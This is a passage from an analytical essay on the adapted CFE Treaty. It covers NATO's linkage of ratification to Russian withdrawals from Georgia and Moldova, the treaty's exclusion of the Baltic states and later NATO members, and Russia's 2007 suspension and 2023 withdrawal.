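Every party had to ratify the agreement before it took effect because the old system, in which members of a bloc shared its ceilings, could hardly have run alongside the new one. If the agreement had taken effect after 20 ratifications, Poland might have had an independent national ceiling while Russia still counted Polish tanks in the Eastern group.

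The parties had dealt with delayed ratification of the original treaty in 1992 by applying it provisionally. At the 2006 review conference, Russia proposed doing the same with the adapted treaty, but according to SIPRI the proposal failed.

Only four states ratified the adaptation agreement. Dunay records that Belarus completed its procedures on 18 July 2000 and deposited its ratification on 6 October. Ukraine had ratified by late 2002 but never deposited the document, so its ratification did not count. Kazakhstan ratified later, and Russia ratified in 2004 (in June, according to RFE/RL's *Conventional Forces In Europe*). Until then, Russia was urging other states to ratify although it had not done so itself. In December 2002 the Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, accused the United States and Turkey in particular of artificial delay, although it had been considering the agreement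 since February.

Twenty-seven of the 30 states had still not deposited their instruments of ratification by 2007. Twenty-two of them belonged to NATO, and the others were Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine. Even if every NATO member had ratified, the agreement could not have entered into force without the other five.

### What Russia promised and what it did

The parties adopted a Final Act on the day they signed the agreement. The White House (1999) described its contents as political commitments, which are not legally binding. OSCE's *Final Act of the Conference of the States Parties to the Treaty* (1999) records Russia's promise to remove heavy weapons from Moldova, and a joint statement attached to it contains Russia's promises to Georgia. Russia's promise to withdraw all its troops from Moldova is in OSCE's *Istanbul Summit Declaration* (1999).

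The table compares these commitments with the situation at the end of 2007. The outcomes up to 2003 come mainly from Dunay and the later ones from SIPRI.

| Commitment | Deadline | Outcome by the end of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to agreed equipment levels, including on the flank | None | Within the adapted treaty's limits in January 2002, but not the lower limits in force |
| Georgia: hold no more than 153 tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles and 140 artillery pieces | 31 December 2000 | Done on time |
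| Georgia: remove treaty-limited equipment from the Vaziani and Gudauta bases and the Tbilisi repair facilities | 31 December 2000 | Overall cuts made on time, but Russia refused an inspection at Gudauta |
| Georgia: close the Vaziani base | 1 July 2001 | Handed over on time |
| Georgia: close the Gudauta base | 1 July 2001 | Not handed over; a Russian contingent remained |
| Georgia: agree how long the Batumi and Akhalkalaki bases would operate | End of 2000 | Agreed in 2005 to close them during 2008; closure almost complete |
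| Moldova: withdraw or destroy treaty-limited equipment | End of 2001 | Done in November 2001 |
| Moldova: withdraw all forces | End of 2002 | Not done |
| Moldova: remove or destroy ammunition | No separate date | Partly done, then deadlock |

Russia did most of what it had promised on heavy weapons. By the end of 2000 it had withdrawn or destroyed 59 tanks, 403 armoured combat vehicles and 29 artillery pieces in Georgia. Subtracting these from the holdings Boese reported in 1999 leaves 82 tanks, 78 armoured combat vehicles and 137 artillery pieces, all within the agreed limits.

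Gudauta was harder because it lies in Abkhazia, which Georgia did not control. Abkhaz leaders said the base served peacekeeping and closing it would make a settlement more difficult. The Russian defence ministry said it needed more time to build housing in Russia for the troops. Jamestown Foundation's *CFE Treaty Dead and Buried in Georgia*, which is strongly critical of Moscow, concedes that the garrison was small but says Russia blocked inspections and falsely claimed to have closed the base. Dunay also reports that Russia turned away British inspectors. Without an inspection, the other parties could not confirm what remained there.

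Russia promised only to negotiate about its bases at Batumi and Akhalkalaki, a weaker commitment than many later accounts suggest. The Hudson Institute, for example, describes a commitment to withdraw all Russian bases from Georgia. Russia finished the negotiations about five years late, but it agreed to leave both bases.

Russia had about 2,600 soldiers in Moldova, according to RFE/RL (1999). They were in separatist Transnistria, where two depots held some 42,000 tons of ammunition. Before the summit Russia had wanted until 2005 to withdraw, but foreign diplomats negotiated the date down to 2002. The United States offered $30 million towards the cost. But by December 2002 only six trainloads of ammunition had left, and Dunay thought that at that pace the withdrawal might take decades.

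The Transnistrian authorities obstructed the trains, but Russia also had reason to delay, because it wanted a political settlement of Transnistria's status before its troops left. In December 2002 the OSCE states accepted a new target date, the end of 2003, and Russia got the words "provided necessary conditions are in place" added. Moldova immediately declared that these conditions could only be technical. In 2003 Russia drafted a settlement, but the parties did not sign it, and Russia missed the new date too.

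### What the other states promised

Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had promised to lower their ceilings, from a combined 4,000 tanks to 3,405, but these cuts also depended on adaptation. The Czech and Hungarian reductions would take effect only after the "successful and satisfactory conclusion of the adaptation process". Poland and Slovakia planned to make theirs through procedures in the adapted treaty. By delaying ratification, NATO also delayed limits that Russia had wanted in Central Europe.

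In the Final Act, all 30 parties also promised to "move forward expeditiously" with ratification, and Russia could cite this promise when it complained about NATO's delay. But the same sentence stresses full implementation of the existing treaty, and Russia was then well over its flank limits.

### How NATO's condition changed

President Clinton set the first condition on the day of signature, when he said he would send the agreement to the Senate only when Russia had reduced its forces to the adapted treaty's flank levels (Clinton, 1999, *Statement on the Agreement Modifying the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty*). His condition did not mention Russian forces in Georgia or Moldova.

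In May 2000, NATO foreign ministers meeting in Florence applied a similar condition to the whole alliance. They said in their communiqué that Russia's equipment in the North Caucasus had to come within treaty limits "if entry into force is to be possible". They also referred to the commitments in the Final Act and said they looked for early withdrawals from Moldova and Georgia, but did not make these an equally explicit condition. In June 2001 the United States came closer to doing so, saying that ratification required compliance with the limits "consistent with" the Final Act and the summit declaration.

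Russia's return to the adapted flank limits removed the first obstacle to ratification. At the Prague summit in November 2002, NATO leaders welcomed the reductions and said that fulfilling the outstanding commitments on Georgia and Moldova would "create the conditions" for ratification. In June 2004, according to Civil Georgia's *NATO Urges Russia to Implement 1999 Commitments for Troop Withdrawal*, the alliance officially linked ratification to these commitments again. The 22 NATO members in the treaty repeated this position at the 2006 review conference, welcoming significant progress in Georgia and calling for renewed efforts in Moldova (NATO 2006).

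A Russian spokesman complained in January 2003 that NATO had forgotten about the flank levels when that "pretext" stopped working, and had found another. The complaint was partly unfair, because the Florence communiqué had already mentioned Georgia and Moldova. But NATO had given those two countries more weight after Russia met the condition that NATO had stated most clearly. For Moldova, the new condition required a complete Russian withdrawal, including troops without treaty-limited equipment.

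### Whether the promises were part of the bargain

NATO treated the agreement and Russia's promises on troop withdrawals as one settlement. States had adopted both in Istanbul, and the adapted treaty's preamble takes note of the Final Act. The promises also concerned a matter the treaty covers, the host state's consent to foreign forces. Georgia and Moldova had signed the agreement after receiving Russia's assurances, and it could not take effect unless both ratified it. Georgia told the 2001 review conference that its parliament would not ratify until Russia had carried out its commitments in full.

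Russia replied that the promises were bilateral and political, and that they had "no bearing on the CFE Treaty". The text supports calling them political, since the same preamble refers to "political commitments" and Article 31 requires only ratifications. NATO had no legal basis for claiming that the agreement required the withdrawals first. Russia also had no legal basis for demanding that NATO's parliaments ratify, because a state that has signed a treaty can still decide not to join it.

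Russia's joint statement with Georgia was bilateral, but its commitment to leave Moldova appears in a declaration by all the OSCE states. Space War's *The Facts Of CFE Part One*, a commentary sympathetic to Moscow, denies that Russia promised to withdraw weapons or units from either country. This is contradicted by the documents, which set dates for closing the Vaziani and Gudauta bases, removing treaty-limited equipment from Moldova and withdrawing the troops there.

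NATO's argument that foreign forces needed the host's consent was stronger for some forces than for others. The adapted treaty's consent clause applies to treaty-limited equipment, which Russia had removed from Moldova by November 2001. Dunay nevertheless considers the remaining troops a violation of the adapted treaty. The 1990 treaty's rule on foreign forces is a firmer basis for the complaint. In 2006 the NATO members listed stationing without the host's agreement among the continuing problems in carrying out the 1990 treaty, which was still in force.

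### The case for ratifying first

Western critics thought NATO was giving up too much to keep its leverage. Dunay argued in 2003 that the alliance should abandon its "static" policy of waiting for full compliance and ratify "up front" to reward Russia for what it had already done. He thought the war in Chechnya no longer justified delay, and that NATO should not make the treaty wait for a final settlement in Transnistria, whose leaders benefited from the lack of one.

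Dunay expected NATO to keep some influence even under this policy. Thirty ratifications would take years, and NATO could continue to press Russia during that time. Georgia or Moldova could also still block the adapted treaty's entry into force.

He also identified the main danger in his own proposal. If every other state ratified, Georgia and Moldova would be the last obstacles to the treaty, and the pressure would fall on them instead of on Russia. This was a serious risk for Georgia. Russia had imposed visa requirements on it in early 2001, at about the time gas deliveries stopped, and Dunay thought Russia was probably trying to obtain Georgia's consent to keep Russian troops there.

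Another reply is that ratification might not have kept Russia in the treaty. Wilcox includes NATO's refusal to ratify among Russia's grievances but concludes that Moscow finally abandoned the treaty because it wanted to dominate its neighbours, increasingly by using its armed forces. If that is right, the same conflict over host consent would have arisen even with the adapted treaty in force. Ratifying would still have tested Russia's intentions and removed one of Moscow's main complaints.

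The effect of the linkage on Russia's withdrawals is hard to measure. Dunay noticed that Russia often acted around large meetings. Three trainloads of equipment left Moldova just before the Istanbul summit, another left in time for a ministerial meeting in November 2000, and Russia destroyed ten tanks a few weeks after the 2001 review conference. The timing suggests that Russia cared about public criticism, but not that it was acting to obtain ratification. The 2005 agreement on the Georgian bases came while NATO's condition was in force, but Georgia had also been pressing for their closure.

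### Parallel steps

NATO softened its position only after Russia had threatened to suspend the treaty. At Russia's request, the parties held an extraordinary conference in Vienna in June 2007, but could not agree on a final document. NATO (2007) expressed regret at this and said 25 of the 30 parties had supported its proposals.

That autumn the United States, with the other allies' support, offered Russia a package of "parallel actions". NATO members would no longer wait for Russia to finish withdrawing before they moved towards ratification. According to NATO (2007), the two sides discussed the package in Bad Saarow, Paris and Madrid, and at a ministerial meeting on 7 December. Five days later Russia suspended its implementation of the treaty.

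The allies kept the offer open. In a statement of 28 March 2008, NATO set out the main terms:

- NATO members would move forward on ratification while Russia took specific, agreed steps on its forces and facilities in Georgia and Moldova.
- NATO and Russia would urge all parties to observe the adapted treaty's ceilings until it entered into force.
- They would define "substantial combat forces", the phrase NATO had used in its 1997 pledge about deployments in new member states.
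- After entry into force, the parties would review the treaty and consider changing the ceilings where possible.

This was a better offer than the one Russia had refused for five years, but the exchange was uneven. Russia could decide on its own to withdraw a garrison, while 27 states still had to deposit their ratifications before the treaty could enter into force. NATO could promise to "move forward", but it could not promise that every parliament would approve, and it had no control over Georgia's. The order of events was also a problem for Russia, which wanted changes to the flank rules and NATO's equipment levels, because NATO offered to discuss such concerns in a review once the treaty was in force, without promising a result.

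The allies had reasons not to offer more. SIPRI judged that NATO members and the states waiting to join would not accept a treaty substantially rewritten for one party at the apparent expense of the others' security. An earlier review would also have reopened the 1999 bargain before anyone had tested it.

The war between Russia and Georgia in August 2008 ended any realistic chance of agreement. A former senior US official told Arms Control Today on 14 August that new diplomatic solutions were unlikely soon (*Georgian Conflict Clouds Future Arms Pacts*). On 26 August Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent. The package required Russia to resolve the dispute over its forces on Georgian territory, but Russia now denied that Abkhazia was Georgian territory. According to SIPRI, the proposal formally remained open through 2008, while Russia turned to vague ideas for a wider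 European security treaty. The Jamestown Foundation reported that Russia also planned to upgrade the base at Gudauta.

### Tying a cap to another dispute

The main argument for a link like NATO's is that states can use ratification as leverage only once. The Istanbul commitments had no penalties and no court to enforce them, so withholding ratification was one of the few peaceful means of pressure. A government that breaks promises it made when signing a treaty also gives others reason to doubt that it will respect the treaty's limits. For small states with foreign troops on their soil, such as Georgia and Moldova, the link meant that larger countries would not accept a new arms control system while ignoring those troops.

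Tying ratification to troop withdrawals works only if the other side values the new limit more than the deployments it must give up. Russia wanted the higher flank limit but was already acting as if it applied, so ratification offered Russia less than it had in 1999. NATO was also in little hurry, since it continued to receive data and inspect Russian units under the old treaty until December 2007.

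Meanwhile, every party went without the new treaty's improvements. These included territorial ceilings and quarterly reports on where ground equipment was. Boese notes that the treaty would also have raised the inspections each state had to accept from 15 to 20 per cent of its declared units and sites. Norway and Poland went without these protections because ammunition remained in Transnistria, where separatists who lost nothing by the delay were obstructing its removal.

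A narrower condition would have been easier to defend. The parties could have written it into the agreement, confined it to treaty-limited equipment and host consent, and specified who would decide when Russia had met it. Russia would then have known in 1999 what it had to do, and NATO could not have changed the emphasis later. Moscow might have refused to sign, but the parties would have discovered the disagreement before designing a treaty that depended on being ratified.

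Even without such a clause, NATO had an option between ratifying at once and waiting. Under Article 31, only deposited ratifications count toward entry into force, and Ukraine had shown a state could ratify without depositing its ratification. After Russia's flank reductions in 2002, NATO's parliaments could have approved the agreement while their governments held back the documents until Russia opened Gudauta to inspection and settled the terms of its presence with Georgia. Russia would have been much surer of a reward for taking the remaining steps, and Georgia would not have had to hold out alone.

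## Covering states and territory outside the original treaty

No new state could join the CFE Treaty while NATO withheld ratification of the 1999 adapted treaty over Russian forces in Georgia and Moldova. The original 1990 treaty had no accession clause, and the adapted treaty, which had one, was not in force. Seven more countries joined NATO in March 2004. Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia were already parties to the CFE Treaty, but Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia were not. A British minister told Parliament that these four would have to wait for the adapted treaty (Hansard, 2004).

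NATO therefore included land on Russia's border that had no CFE ceiling. It also had six members, including Poland and Hungary, that the treaty still placed in the same group as Russia.

### Why the Baltic states stayed out

In 1990 the Baltic states were inside the treaty area as part of the Soviet Union's Baltic military district. They formally dissociated themselves from the treaty in October 1991, soon after regaining independence. According to *The Adapted CFE Treaty and the Admission of the Baltic States* (Lachowski, 2002), they feared that taking part would legitimise a prolonged Soviet military presence on their soil. They took no share of the Soviet entitlement when it was divided at Tashkent. At first they lost little by staying out, because the flank limits still restricted Russian forces near Estonia and Latvia.

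Being outside the treaty became a disadvantage for the Baltic states in 1996, when the Flank Document let Russia keep 600 armoured combat vehicles in the Pskov region, next to Estonia and Latvia. Lachowski puts the previous limit there at 180. The Baltic states had no vote on the change, and Latvia's foreign minister, Valdis Birkavs, said they had been "to some extent sacrificed for the benefit of general interest". The three states then lobbied other governments to make sure they could join the adapted treaty, although they worried that joining might harm their chances of entering NATO.

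### Land without a ceiling

The treaty's area of application included only the parties' own territory. An American tank that moved from Germany to Estonia would therefore not have counted against any zone limit or the United States' national limit, and Russia could not have inspected it.

Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, called this a "legal black hole". Lachowski's figures for about 2002 show that it contained very little equipment.

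| Equipment held | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania together | 3 | 76 | 114 |
| Russia, Leningrad military district | 320 | 103 | 690 |
| Russia, Kaliningrad region | 811 | 865 | 345 |

Russia was worried about a possible NATO build-up, and Ivanov said its reaction would depend on whether the alliance built airfields, held large exercises and flew military aircraft 200 kilometres from St Petersburg. Richter likewise objects in *Sub-Regional Arms Control for the Baltics* that the 2004 enlargement created a zone near the city where no legally binding rule prevented a build-up.

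The Baltic states had a similar complaint about Kaliningrad. Russia kept about 2,000 heavy ground weapons there, but the treaty allowed it some 15,000, according to Lachowski. The limit was so high that it hardly protected Lithuania or Poland, and Russia had offered only a political promise of restraint.

Slovenia caused less concern because it is far from Russia. Albania and Croatia joined NATO in 2009, Montenegro in 2017 and North Macedonia in 2020, and none of them was a party to the CFE Treaty. Croatia and the Yugoslav federation, which then included Montenegro, had accepted ceilings under the 1996 Florence Agreement, a separate arms control agreement for part of the former Yugoslavia.

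Finland and Sweden had chosen to stay out of the treaty. Their defence plans relied on mobilising reservists and on many small, dispersed weapons stores, and the treaty's inspections and data exchange might have revealed where those stores were. Finland still benefited from the flank limits on Russia, and in 2000 the two countries agreed on an extra evaluation visit to each other's forces every year. Finland joined NATO in April 2023, seven months before Russia's withdrawal from the treaty took effect, and added about 1,300 kilometres to the alliance's border with Russia. When Sweden joined in March 2024, ten of NATO's 32 members had never been parties to the CFE Treaty.

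### How a state would have joined

The adapted treaty, in the text published by the OSCE, opens accession to any OSCE state with land in Europe between the Atlantic and the Urals. The procedure has five steps:

1. The applicant sends a written request to the Dutch government. It lists its types of equipment and proposes its own national and territorial ceilings.
2. The Dutch government informs the parties, which must start meeting in the Joint Consultative Group within 21 days. They may ask for more information and may invite the applicant to attend.
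3. The parties negotiate the terms and decide by consensus, taking each application separately.
4. They write the terms into an accession agreement, which every party must approve.
5. The applicant ratifies and deposits its instrument of accession. It becomes a party ten days later.

The text contains no formula for a newcomer's ceilings. Lachowski reproduces a proposal by Bolving, of the Danish Institute of International Affairs, for national ceilings of 150 tanks each for Estonia and Latvia and 200 for Lithuania, with territorial ceilings 50 higher for each country. Together, the three countries could then have owned 500 tanks, although they had only three tanks at the time. Lachowski expected their allies to help fill the new allowances. Accession on these terms would have limited any build-up but still allowed quite a large one.

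The rules on temporary deployments would have mattered even more. Under Bolving's proposal, the three countries could have had a total of 650 tanks on their territory, including foreign ones. If each had also hosted an exceptional deployment, the total would have risen to 2,027, or to 1,109 under the lower limit for flank countries. Lachowski suggested applying the flank rule to at least Estonia and Latvia, provided that Russia and Belarus accepted similar restrictions on adjacent regions.

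Any one of the 30 parties could have blocked an application to join. Dunay recalls that Turkey did this to Cyprus under the Open Skies Treaty, which provides for unarmed observation flights. He thought a veto less likely under the CFE Treaty, because a state kept out remains free of all its limits. The neighbour that most fears such a state therefore has the strongest reason to let it join. Russia could still have used its veto to demand lower ceilings for an applicant, but it would have risked leaving that state with no ceilings at all.

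### What Russia asked and what the Baltic states promised

In 2002 Russia wanted the Baltic states to accept CFE limits before they entered NATO. Its chief delegate to the Joint Consultative Group, Vladislav Chernov, also asked them not to build up weapons or host foreign troops until the adapted treaty took effect. According to a press report cited by Dunay, Ivanov said the Baltic states' absence from the treaty was Moscow's only real objection to their joining NATO.

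The Baltic governments answered that they could not join a treaty that was not open to them. Each also said something about its intentions:

- **Lithuania** was the most forthcoming. President Valdas Adamkus said in September 2002 that it would seek to join once the adapted treaty was in force and open to all European democracies.
- **Estonia** was more guarded. Prime Minister Siim Kallas said it intended to join, but a senior foreign ministry official later said only that it was seriously considering this and would put its national interests first.
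- **Latvia** said that it had never refused to join. Its prime minister, Andris Berzins, expected NATO membership to oblige it to do so.

Dunay thought the applicants should work out in advance how much equipment they intended to hold. Publishing those figures as voluntary ceilings would have given Russia something to measure deployments against, but it would also have weakened the applicants' bargaining position before Russia had offered any new limit in Kaliningrad.

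Russia raised the matter again when it ratified the adapted treaty in June 2004. According to RFE/RL's *EU's Barroso Disappointed By Russia On CFE Treaty*, it was concerned that the three Baltic states could host NATO troops near its western border. By 2007 Lithuania had adopted NATO's condition. The Baltic Times' *Baltics react to Kremlin treaty pullout* reports that its foreign minister said Lithuania would like to join after the signatories had ratified the treaty and Russia had withdrawn its troops from Moldova and Georgia.

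### NATO members in the Eastern group

The 1990 treaty lists the members of each group by name, so Poland, the Czech Republic and Hungary stayed on the Eastern list after they joined NATO in 1999, as did Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia after they joined in 2004. Russia had argued that enlarging NATO without first modernising the CFE Treaty would violate the treaty, according to Dunay and Zellner. NATO saw no legal connection between its enlargement and the treaty's modernisation.

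The 1999 enlargement had already raised the combined tank limits of NATO's members above the treaty's ceiling of 20,000 for each group of states. The accession of Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia raised the total to 25,992, while the Soviet successor states could hold 13,150. NATO's members could therefore hold about twice as many tanks, although the treaty had set equal limits for the two groups and its numbers had not changed.

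The next table adds up all five categories of equipment. It uses Arms Control Association figures for the national limits in force and the holdings reported in January 2007.

| | Items of equipment |
|---|---|
| Ceilings of one group in 1990 | 78,800 |
| Limits of NATO's 22 members in the treaty | 101,697 |
| Holdings of those 22 members | 61,281 |
| Russia's limits | 28,216 |
| Russia's holdings | 23,266 |

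NATO's combined limits were 29 per cent above the 1990 limit for one group. Russia argued that enlargement could take the alliance over the agreed limits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, calls this argument false, pointing out that the limits applied to the Western group, to which the newer NATO members never belonged.

That reply is legally correct. NATO's actual holdings were 22 per cent below the ceilings for one group of states, so the alliance would have met even the limit Russia had in mind. But the reply does not address Russia's political complaint. Under its mandate, the treaty was meant to end destabilising disparities, and NATO now had more than two and a half times as much equipment as Russia, with the right to add another 40,000 items.

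Frozen membership also weakened the rule that a state could inspect a member of its own group no more than five times a year. Germany and Poland were now allies in different groups, so the rule did not apply between them. In principle, NATO members could have used up all the inspections Poland had to accept and left Russia none.

### "Substantial combat forces"

NATO's main reassurance to Russia about its new members was a political promise. In March 1997 NATO announced that it did not plan to station large forces there permanently, and it repeated this in May in the *Founding Act on Mutual Relations, Cooperation and Security*, which it signed with Russia. "In the current and foreseeable security environment", NATO would rely on its ability to reinforce its members instead of on "additional permanent stationing of substantial combat forces". In October 2002 it told the Joint Consultative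 Group that the promise covered all current and future members, including the Baltic states.

Deni (2017) stresses that the Founding Act is a political agreement, not a binding treaty. Its wording also leaves NATO considerable freedom because it does not define "permanent" or "substantial" and refers to a security environment that could change. The Heritage Foundation's *The 1997 NATO–Russia Founding Act Does Not Prohibit Permanent NATO Bases* concludes that permanent bases are allowed. The Act's text supports this conclusion for small garrisons, but did not support it for large ones while the conditions of 1997 lasted.

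NATO and Russia never agreed on what "substantial" meant. According to *How Russian Violations of the 1997 Founding Act Influence NATO-Russia Relations* (2018), from the Polish research institute PISM, Russia in 1998 and 1999 interpreted the promise as allowing one brigade, usually up to 5,000 soldiers, in each new member state. NATO indirectly accepted this during the adaptation talks. In 2008 and 2009 Russia proposed one brigade for all the new members together. Ten countries had joined since 1999, so the limit would have fallen from ten brigades to one.

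Russia sometimes went further. In early 2003, after Polish press reports that the United States might move bases from Germany to Poland, a Russian foreign ministry spokesman said that NATO's commitments ruled out redeploying bases and heavy weapons there.

The difference mattered after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and NATO sent four battlegroups of about 1,000 soldiers each to Poland and the Baltic states. Together they were smaller than a brigade, so they met even Russia's stricter definition. The United States also rotated an armoured brigade through countries including Germany, Poland and Romania. If all these forces count, NATO was probably above one brigade in total but, as PISM notes, well below one per country. The NATO Defense College also judged that the deployments announced in 2014 and 2016 did not approach the promised threshold.

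### American facilities in Romania and Bulgaria

The United States planned to use military facilities in Romania and Bulgaria, most of them near the Black Sea. President Putin criticised the plan twice in the spring of 2007. A leaked American report, WikiLeaks' *cable 07USNATO340*, records that a Russian official, Ulyanov, complained to NATO that year about the plan and the lack of a definition of "substantial combat forces".

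Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Confronts the West over CFE Treaty at OSCE* describes the sites as mainly logistical, meant to support forces on their way to Asia. It argues that Moscow wanted a say in the security of new NATO members and something to trade for its own presence in Moldova and Georgia, and was not seriously claiming that the sites broke any CFE ceiling.

The treaty would not have counted a supply base without heavy weapons, and the Founding Act expressly allowed NATO "adequate infrastructure" for reinforcements. A garrison with tanks would have been much harder to fit within the treaty's limits. Romania and Bulgaria were on the flank, and American tanks there would have counted against the Western group's flank ceiling of 4,700 tanks in active units. The national limits of Turkey (2,795), Greece (1,735) and Norway (170) already filled that ceiling, so the United States could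 have used only the room these three left free. It could not have used the old exception for temporary deployments, which covered only territory belonging to a state's own group.

The original treaty protected Russia better against American tanks stationed in Romania than against those stationed in Estonia. Romania, a former Warsaw Pact state, had remained a party, so the treaty restricted NATO on its territory.

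### Rules for joining and changing sides

An accession clause is most useful in the original treaty. The CFE parties added theirs in an amendment that needed 30 ratifications, so a dispute about Moldova could keep Estonia from joining. Even without new members, the parties could have closed part of the gap in coverage by counting their own equipment anywhere between the Atlantic and the Urals, including in states outside the treaty. American tanks in Estonia would then at least have counted against the American national ceiling.

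A treaty can also give new members a default ceiling. If the parties had to negotiate every figure, one of them could delay an application for years. They could instead admit a state at once with a ceiling equal to its existing holdings plus a small fixed margin, such as the 40 tanks that the adapted treaty lets any party add between review conferences, and require consensus only for a higher ceiling. A ceiling based on current holdings would reward states for arming before they apply, so the treaty would need to use holdings from an earlier date.

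The choice is harder for states that change alliances. Under purely national ceilings, like those of 1999, a state keeps its allowance and the alliance it joins becomes stronger. The cap Russia wanted for NATO would have prevented this, but Dunay considered it clearly unacceptable and suspected that it could have divided old members from applicants.

Territorial ceilings offer a compromise because a state can bring its own army into a new alliance without adding room under its ceiling for its allies' armies. The parties could freeze the state's territorial ceiling on the day it joins and allow increases only by agreement. The 1990 treaty left such cases to a conference, and in practice the old limits stayed in place. These limits put NATO at little disadvantage, so it had no reason to hurry to change them.

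## Suspension and withdrawal from 2007 to 2023

Russia took almost 16 years to leave the CFE Treaty. It stopped carrying out its obligations on 12 December 2007, left the Joint Consultative Group in March 2015 and ceased to be a party on 7 November 2023. NATO's members cut back their own cooperation with Russia under the treaty four years after Russia stopped carrying out its obligations, and suspended the treaty altogether only after Russia withdrew.

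### From Munich to the decree

In a speech in Munich on 10 February 2007, President Putin complained that only four states had ratified the adapted treaty and that NATO was moving forces towards Russia's borders. He went further in his annual address to parliament on 26 April. According to a US embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, he called it "expedient" to declare a moratorium on the treaty until every NATO member had ratified it, a proposal that drew the loudest applause of the speech. He also accused NATO of building up bases on Russia's borders and planning missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic. According to JURIST's *Putin halts Russian implemention of Europe arms treaty citing NATO 'build up'* (2007), he said Russia would consider ending its commitments if talks made no progress.

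The speech was only a warning, though some accounts date the suspension from it. Before suspending the treaty, Russia requested an extraordinary conference, which the treaty allows any party to do if it sees exceptional circumstances. Such a conference must open within 15 days and can last up to three weeks. This one met in Vienna from 12 to 15 June and ended without agreement.

Putin signed the suspension decree on 13 July, according to a Russian statement published by the United Nations, and the Kremlin announced it the next day. The suspension was to begin 150 days after the other parties received notice. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Kislyak said Russia was not "closing the door", according to RFE/RL's *Russia Suspends Participation In Key Arms Treaty* (2007). The White House said it would keep talking to Moscow, and the OSCE's chairman asked all the parties to address the underlying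 concerns. NATO offered parallel steps that autumn, but the offer did not produce a settlement within the notice period.

### What Russia wanted

Russia presented six demands in Vienna:

- Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania should come under the treaty.
- NATO's members should lower their combined ceilings to make up for the alliance's enlargement.
- The parties should take a political decision to end the flank limits on Russian territory.
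- They should agree on what "substantial combat forces" meant, and show restraint until they did.
- The adapted treaty should enter into force, or at least apply provisionally, by 1 July 2008.
- The parties should then settle the terms for new members and modernise the treaty further.

Only the fifth of Russia's six demands matched the condition Putin had set in April. Even if every NATO parliament had ratified the adapted treaty that summer, the other five would have remained.

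Russia's flank demand went against the agreement it wanted NATO to ratify. The adapted treaty kept a sub-ceiling for Russia's part of the flank, which Russia had accepted in 1999 and ratified in 2004. Removing the sub-ceiling by political decision would have avoided another 30 ratifications, but it would also have deprived Turkey and Norway of the protection they had defended since 1990. On 16 July, NATO (2007) replied to the decree and specifically mentioned Russia's suspension of the flank regime.

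### Suspending a treaty that mentions only withdrawal

Article XIX, in the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, allows a state to withdraw if "extraordinary events related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give at least 150 days' notice and identify the events. It may also withdraw if another party builds up weapons outside the treaty's limits on a scale that obviously threatens the balance in the treaty area. The treaty does not mention suspension.

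Russia nevertheless modelled its suspension on this article, citing "extraordinary circumstances" and keeping to the 150-day period. Hollis (2007) noted in *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation* that the decree raised the legal questions of when a state may suspend its treaty obligations and what the consequences are.

Russia's best argument was that a state entitled to withdraw should also be able to take the milder step of suspension with the same notice. Suspension kept Russia in the treaty and made it easier to resume compliance than withdrawal would have.

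But suspension let Russia keep rights it would have lost by withdrawing, including its seat in the Joint Consultative Group and, for the next four years, its access to other states' data. Notice of withdrawal also obliges the Dutch government to call a conference of all the parties within 21 days, whereas suspension triggers no procedure. The negotiators had agreed on the terms for leaving the treaty, but not that a state could stay in it while ignoring the limits.

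Russia had a second possible argument under general international law. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows suspension if the treaty provides for it or all the parties consent, but neither condition was met. It also allows suspension after a material breach by another party or a fundamental change of circumstances.

Russia's argument from breach was weak, because NATO members' failure to ratify the 1999 agreement did not breach the 1990 treaty, which they were still applying. Its argument from changed circumstances, which it had already used against the flank limits in 1993, was better. The existence of two equal blocs had been an essential basis of the treaty, and one of them no longer existed. However, the change must also radically transform the obligations a state still has to perform. Russia's limits had not changed, and its total holdings were below them.

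Nobody could settle the question with authority, because Russia could have blocked any finding against itself in the Joint Consultative Group.

### Four years of one-sided compliance

According to the Arms Control Association, Russia stopped sharing data and taking part in inspections, and said it was no longer bound by the treaty's limits but had no plans to build up its forces. NATO members continued to apply the treaty to all parties, including Russia, "without prejudice to any future action they might take".

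NATO did not stop implementing the treaty at once because the remaining states would then have lost their data and inspections too, and Russia would have had less of a treaty to return to. The drawback was that Russia received four annual declarations, from 2007 to 2010, without sending a detailed one of its own, so it knew where NATO's brigades were while NATO no longer had the same information about Russia's.

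In 2010 the Obama administration tried to end the deadlock with a draft framework for new negotiations. By mid-2011 the talks had stalled because Russia would not accept the principle that foreign forces need the host country's consent, and would not resume compliance with the 1990 treaty during the negotiations.

Both refusals are understandable from Moscow's side. Accepting host consent in its usual sense would have required Russia to get Georgia's permission to keep its forces in Abkhazia and South Ossetia after the 2008 war. Resuming compliance would have brought back the flank limits before Russia gained anything in return. But NATO could hardly give up host consent, which mattered most to the smallest parties.

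On 22 November 2011 the United States announced that it would stop carrying out certain obligations towards Russia under the treaty. It would no longer accept Russian inspections of its bases or send Russia annual data. The other NATO members in the treaty took similar steps, as did Georgia and Moldova. The United States continued to apply the whole treaty to the other parties, promised not to exceed the numerical limits and offered to resume full implementation if Russia did.

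The United States withheld information from Russia without threatening to increase its own forces. This kept a return to the treaty possible, but it put little pressure on a government that no longer valued the exchange of information.

### The last steps out

Russia continued to attend the Joint Consultative Group after 2011. In March 2015, a year after annexing Crimea, it stopped attending and asked Belarus to represent its interests there. Russia legally remained a party to the treaty but no longer took part in any of its work.

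In December 2021, with Russian forces massing near Ukraine, Moscow demanded that NATO stop enlarging and keep its forces out of countries that had joined since 1997. The United States and its allies replied by urging Russia to observe the CFE Treaty again. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

On 10 May 2023 Russia announced that it would withdraw. In an explanatory note, it accused the United States and its allies of seeking a military confrontation. The Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil reports in *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026) that the foreign ministry later described Finland's accession to NATO and Sweden's application as the last straw. This time Russia followed Article XIX, and its withdrawal took effect on 7 November.

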